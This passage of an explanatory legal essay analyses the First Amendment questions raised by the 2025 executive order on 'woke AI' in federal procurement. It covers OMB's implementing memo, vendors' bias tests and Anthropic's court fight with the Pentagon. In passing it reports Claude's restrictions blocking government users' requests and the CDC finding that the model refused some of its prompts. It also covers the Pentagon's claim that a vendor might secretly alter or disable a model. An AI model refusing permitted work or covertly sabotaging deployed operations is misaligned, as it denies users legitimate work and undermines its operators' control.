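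On the same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake*, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a towing company that an Illinois city had dropped from its towing list after the owner refused to donate to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported his opponent. The majority said officials have wide freedom to choose contractors for reasons such as cost or reliability, provided the reasons are not a pretext. Scalia dissented in both cases, arguing that political favouritism in contracting was a long-standing practice that legislatures could regulate better than courts.

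These cases help AI companies less than they might seem to. In *Umbehr*, the Court expressly declined to decide whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection. The Kansas man's letters to newspapers also had nothing to do with how well he collected trash, whereas a chatbot's answers are what the agency is paying for. The cases are much more useful to a company that loses a federal contract over something its public chatbot said, or because its executives criticised the president.

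### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

All of this matters only if the First Amendment protects the answers. The best precedent for the companies is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's ruling on the Texas and Florida social media laws that Bailey had supported. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained why a platform's choices about its feed are protected. According to the ruling's official summary, a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

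A law requiring every chatbot in the country to be ideologically neutral would look a lot like that. But the order sets terms for a purchase, so *Moody* is most relevant if officials use the purchase to control what a company offers the public.

It is also unclear how far *Moody* applies to chatbots. In a separate opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an algorithm is protected when it carries out people's decisions to remove a message they dislike. She was less sure about systems whose choices are harder to trace to a person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first case to confront the question directly, a Florida judge used Barrett's reasoning to question whether a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the judge was "not prepared" to hold that it was, and that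 the case settled without a definitive answer. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge did let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output.

EFF's brief in that case argues that chatbot output can reflect the choices of both developers and users. Barthold similarly points to developers' choices of training data, goals and guardrails. One supporter of the order, a City Journal writer who helped White House AI czar David Sacks define "woke AI", unintentionally strengthens this argument by saying that AI companies "deliberately select the values" behind their chatbots' answers. If he is right, those answers look more like the companies' own expression, and the government has less power to control them when it isn't buying the chatbot.

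### The stronger objections, and the official defence

Some critics thought the order was unconstitutional. In Roose's New York Times article *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, Genevieve Lakier said the administration seemed to be denying federal money to companies whose outputs it called biased. "That seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning," she said. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* also called the policy a First Amendment violation.

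Jawboning normally means informal pressure, but the order is a formal instruction. In March, a post on the law blog Balkinization (2025) about Trump's earlier orders against DEI argued that the same principles should apply to both, because the question is always whether a promise to use government power is likely to suppress private speech. On this view, even an empty threat can be illegal. But a federal appeals court had just put on hold an injunction against parts of the DEI orders, and in May a trial judge refused to block some of them. The judge found that presidential instructions to subordinates gave the plaintiffs no grounds to sue unless they caused concrete harm (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). An AI company might therefore have to wait for an agency to act on the order before it could sue.

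Lakier's brief comment also doesn't specify which outputs she meant. If the government refuses to buy a model because of the answers it would give federal employees, government speech is a strong defence. Her objection is much stronger if the government refuses because of what the company's chatbot tells the public.

On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He called the effort "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He argued that contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would give them a financial reason to avoid answers that upset the administration. He also accused Republicans of selective outrage because they had not investigated when Musk's chatbot Grok said that xAI tried to train it to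 appeal to the right. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but unequal treatment of Grok and its rivals would be relevant in court.

"Patently" is too strong. Markey acknowledged that the details were still unclear, and his argument fits the Action Plan's wording, which he quoted, better than it fits the order's contract terms.

The administration defended the order as a neutral standard for contractors. Sacks told reporters that contracts would require "a standard of truthfulness", Axios reported, but he also said of the ideologies at issue that "really DEI is the main one". Officials involved in the order told Roose that they needed to use procurement to stop developers from biasing their models. That explanation could hurt the government's case, because it suggests that the order aims to change how companies build their models. The City Journal writer went further,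 predicting that federal contracting requirements would "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence", though he also wrote that companies remained free to choose any ideology they liked. He was an outside adviser, so a court would probably give his account of the order's purpose less weight than an official's.

Rozenshtein's defence of the order is stronger than the administration's because it does not need the standard to be neutral. It rests on the premise that the government is entitled to a viewpoint about its own tools. In a Lawfare article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), he judged the order "likely constitutional", even though he thought its preamble was offensive culture-war material and that no model could be strictly neutral.

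That makes Masnick's conclusion about the order's text more convincing than Noble and Walsh's, although he could have chosen a better precedent. Their argument is more useful for judging what officials might do with the order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Roose that the order's standard was "really vague", and a vague standard makes it easier for an official to punish a company for one unwelcome answer.

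### One answer, four government responses

If a company's chatbot ranks Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, the kind of answer that prompted Bailey's letters, the legal position depends on how the government responds.

An agency with no existing contract might decline to buy the model. Masnick's argument applies fully here, and Noble and Walsh's concession appears to cover it too. Lakier and Markey would object even here, at least if the agency was reacting to the public chatbot, but the company would have a difficult case because the Court left bidders' rights undecided in *Umbehr* and the agency could point to price or performance. The company's best evidence would be a purchasing file listing the ranking as the reason, especially if the agency had bought a rival that ranked a Democrat last. The order offers little support for such a rejection, because its neutrality principle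 makes an exception for judgments that users ask for, and a user who requests a ranking is asking for a judgment.

If the agency already has a contract, it might cancel it and charge the company for removing the model. Masnick's reasoning supports the decision to stop using the product, but he did not discuss the charge. *Umbehr* and *O'Hare* now apply, and it matters a great deal where the ranking appeared. If the federal version produced it, the agency can say that it was unhappy with what it bought. If the federal version passed its tests and only the public version produced the ranking, the cancellation looks like punishment for speaking to other people, and Noble and Walsh's argument begins to apply. A court would want to see:

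- emails and dates showing what prompted the cancellation
- whether the agency tested its own version and gave the company time to fix it
- how it treated other vendors whose models gave comparable answers
- whether the charge matched the real cost of removal.

An official might instead tell the company to change the ranking in its public chatbot or lose the contract. Masnick's defence of the order would not cover this demand, because he called an attempt to force an AI system to reflect the government's views a clearer violation. Noble and Walsh's argument applies directly. The HIV funding case supports it, and so does *Moody* if chatbot answers are speech. Rozenshtein's defence also fails, because it depends on the company being free to sell a "WokeGPT" to anyone else. The main evidence would be a document or witness showing that the official made the demand and tied it to the contract.

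The case is harder if nobody makes a demand and the company quietly changes its public chatbot to please the government. Noble and Walsh would still object, but a user who sued would have to show that the company made the change because of the government and not for its own reasons. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed on a similar point. The best proof would probably be in the company's internal records, which a company hoping for federal contracts would have little reason to volunteer.

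Finally, a prosecutor might threaten to investigate the company over the ranking. The government is buying nothing, so neither *American Library Association* nor the government speech doctrine would help the prosecutor. Masnick's older argument about partisan chatbots applies, and so does the *Vullo* test for coercion. The threatening letter would be the main evidence of coercion, and the prosecutor would need evidence of ordinary fraud to justify it.

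A company would still have to be willing to sue. The Brennan Center pointed out that Amazon sued in 2019, alleging that it had lost a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract because of Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos. The case ended without a ruling on that claim after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had recently won Defense Department agreements worth up to $200 million each. Rozenshtein doubted that a big AI company would sue a government it hoped to sell to. Lakier also thought the order might go unchallenged even if it was unconstitutional, and said she was surprised by "how easily these powerful companies have folded".

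## How the order was applied, and the Anthropic case

As of December 2026, no AI company is known to have challenged the order in court. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, after Trump called it "woke" and the Pentagon labelled it a security risk, but that dispute was about how the military could use its model, Claude, and about the company's public criticism. In practice, the order mostly meant paperwork for vendors.

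### The budget office's guidance

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to judge compliance mainly from vendors' documents. Whenever an agency seeks an LLM, it must ask for:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
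- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the Unbiased AI Principles.

Agencies may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, such as a chatbot that will answer the public. They can request system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. They can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That includes American states as well as foreign countries, so an agency could ask whether a company changed its model to comply with a state law against algorithmic discrimination.

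Vought's memo is milder than the order. He restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and never mentions diversity, equity and inclusion at all. Masnick had pictured an official judging a model's historical accuracy, but under the memo that official may only have to check that the vendor sent the right documents. However, agencies are also supposed to make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. An official who wanted to punish a company for an unwelcome answer could therefore still do so.

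The memo also undercuts Masnick's claim that the order would limit the use of open models. Agencies do not have to apply the requirements to an LLM they acquire under a free, open-source licence, although they should check the model against the principles before using it.

Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

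In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) objected that vendors would be grading themselves, since the memo does not require independent tests. She also called its treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole", because most of the big developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency.

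Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined a coalition that told the budget office Grok violated the order. The coalition cited responses from Grok that claimed "white genocide" in South Africa and apparently cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of such repercussions. Grok stayed on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

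This is some evidence for the unequal treatment that Senator Markey had alleged. It would be much stronger if an agency had rejected one of Grok's rivals for comparable answers, but no such case is known.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, drafted its own clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March 6 draft would have overridden sellers' commercial licence terms, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in its *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) that the clause would, among other things, reduce competition and raise the government's costs. Masnick had made a similar prediction about the order.

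GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft pulled back from a licence to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft also capped what a vendor would owe for decommissioning, which the order had left open-ended, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before an agency ended a contract for cause. GSA was still asking for comments on the draft.

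### Government versions and bias tests

Separate government versions of the kind Masnick had predicted exist, but there is no public evidence that any vendor made one to satisfy the order. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, since March 2025, four months before Trump signed the order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial product and permitted work such as offensive cyber operations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model in 2025 and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts.

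These differences support Rozenshtein's point that a company can treat federal customers differently without changing its public product, but they don't show how the models answer political questions. Hickok notes that the public can't see the "government versions" or the results of any tests agencies run on them.

Companies published some figures on political bias after the order. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less political bias than their predecessors on roughly 500 prompts. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any. In November, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same topic from opposing political sides, and scored how evenly the models treated them. The scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude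 Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

The argument in July 2025 had lacked such numbers. They still warrant caution, because each company designed its own test and used AI models to grade the answers. A model could also treat left and right alike in Anthropic's test and still repeat the falsehoods that Hickok's coalition attributed to Grok, because the test measures even-handedness rather than accuracy. Vought's memo, issued a month after Anthropic's test, mentions paired political prompts as one kind of evidence that agencies may request.

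### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, adopted stricter rules of its own. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints" and banned models with ideological "tuning", as quoted in *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*, a Techdirt guest article by Andy Jung of TechFreedom. The order lets a vendor disclose ideological judgments, but the passage on tuning that Jung quotes has no such exception. Hegseth also wanted every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", and this rule led to the conflict with Anthropic.

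Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In negotiations that began in the fall of 2025, the company agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

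On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a national-security label that bars a supplier's products from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

On February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation came days later. Jung writes that the government had never applied the designation to an American company before. The Treasury and the State Department, among others, cut Anthropic off, and the company estimated the measures could cost it billions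 of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### The ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Rita Lin, the federal trial judge who heard the California case, blocked the government's measures on March 26. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for protected speech. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including the retaliation claim.

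A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation. Lin answered that Amodei had taken part in a public debate about how the government should use AI. She cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on business relationships as separate from speech.

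Lin relied on the officials' own words to determine the motive. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric, and the four-page Pentagon memo behind the designation listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had stayed silent. Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The day after the designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

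Lin held that the government was not owed the deference courts give it as a customer, as in *Umbehr*, because it had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had shut Anthropic out of every agency and told private businesses to boycott the company. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more deferential test.

Lin did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that she left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and she wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another AI vendor.

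### The government's case, and the appeals court

The government's best argument is that if the armed forces depend on a model, its maker should not get to decide which lawful missions it may serve. Joel Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over military uses.

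The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In Lin's court, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access or shut down a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then relied on the possibility that Anthropic might secretly change a future version. The argument about control doesn't depend on sabotage, and it is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but not to forbid a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

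The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, however, sided with the government. On September 25 it voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the second law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority did not accept that the company's support for AI regulation was the reason. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

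Much of the judges' disagreement was about what the statute covers. Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed it at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive and deliberate subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a risk merely for being willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon found unreasonable.

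The two rulings are partly compatible, because they concern different statutes and Lin also ruled on Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. But both courts examined the Pentagon's March 3 decision, and they disagree about the reason for it. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

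Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

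### Why neither ruling decides the order's fate

Neither court considered whether an agency may reject a model because of its answers. The Pentagon's memo mentioned that a model might contain "hidden biases", but the complaints in it were about Anthropic's use limits, trustworthiness and statements to the press. The budget office's guidance does not cover the national security systems at issue. The clearest connection to the order is that Trump called Anthropic "woke" after it defied him, though he was not describing anything Claude had written.

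Lin's ruling is consistent with Masnick's 2025 view that the government may refuse to buy a model it dislikes. She objected to the punishment that went with the refusal. Rozenshtein's brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit does not contradict his defence of the order, because Hegseth's boycott was meant to stop Anthropic from selling to many of its other customers.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could be more useful to the government in a future case about the order. If a vendor refused to sign a neutrality clause, officials could say they dropped the vendor over an essential contract term, as the Pentagon said of Anthropic. The vendor would have a better case if officials had first attacked its public statements or tried to stop its other customers from buying the product.

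### Masnick and Jung on the dispute

Masnick headlined his Techdirt article on the dispute "AI Bros Wanted Trump. Now They Learn What Happens When You Tell Him No". Jung, writing after the March injunction, accuses the administration of being torn between "deregulation and despotism". His main evidence is the legislative framework for AI in which the White House had asked Congress that month to stop the government from "coercing technology providers, including AI providers, to ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons. Jung contrasts this request with the order, Hegseth's ban on ideological tuning and the treatment of Anthropic.

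The contrast is embarrassing for the administration, but the Anthropic dispute only partly matches what the framework condemns. The framework is about content, while the Pentagon wanted to change how it could use Claude. The ban on tuning is closer, although the administration can answer that the ban applies only to models the Pentagon uses. That answer doesn't cover Trump's threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic failed to cooperate during the phase-out, because he was threatening to use powers that no ordinary customer has.

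Jung also writes that the First Amendment bars the government from deciding what counts as truth. That claim is too broad when applied to government purchases, since an agency has to judge whether the tools it buys are accurate.

Techdirt's other big complaint about federal AI policy in 2026 was control over the release of new models, including what it described as a secret framework for reviewing them. Those reviews concern a model's hacking ability, not its politics.
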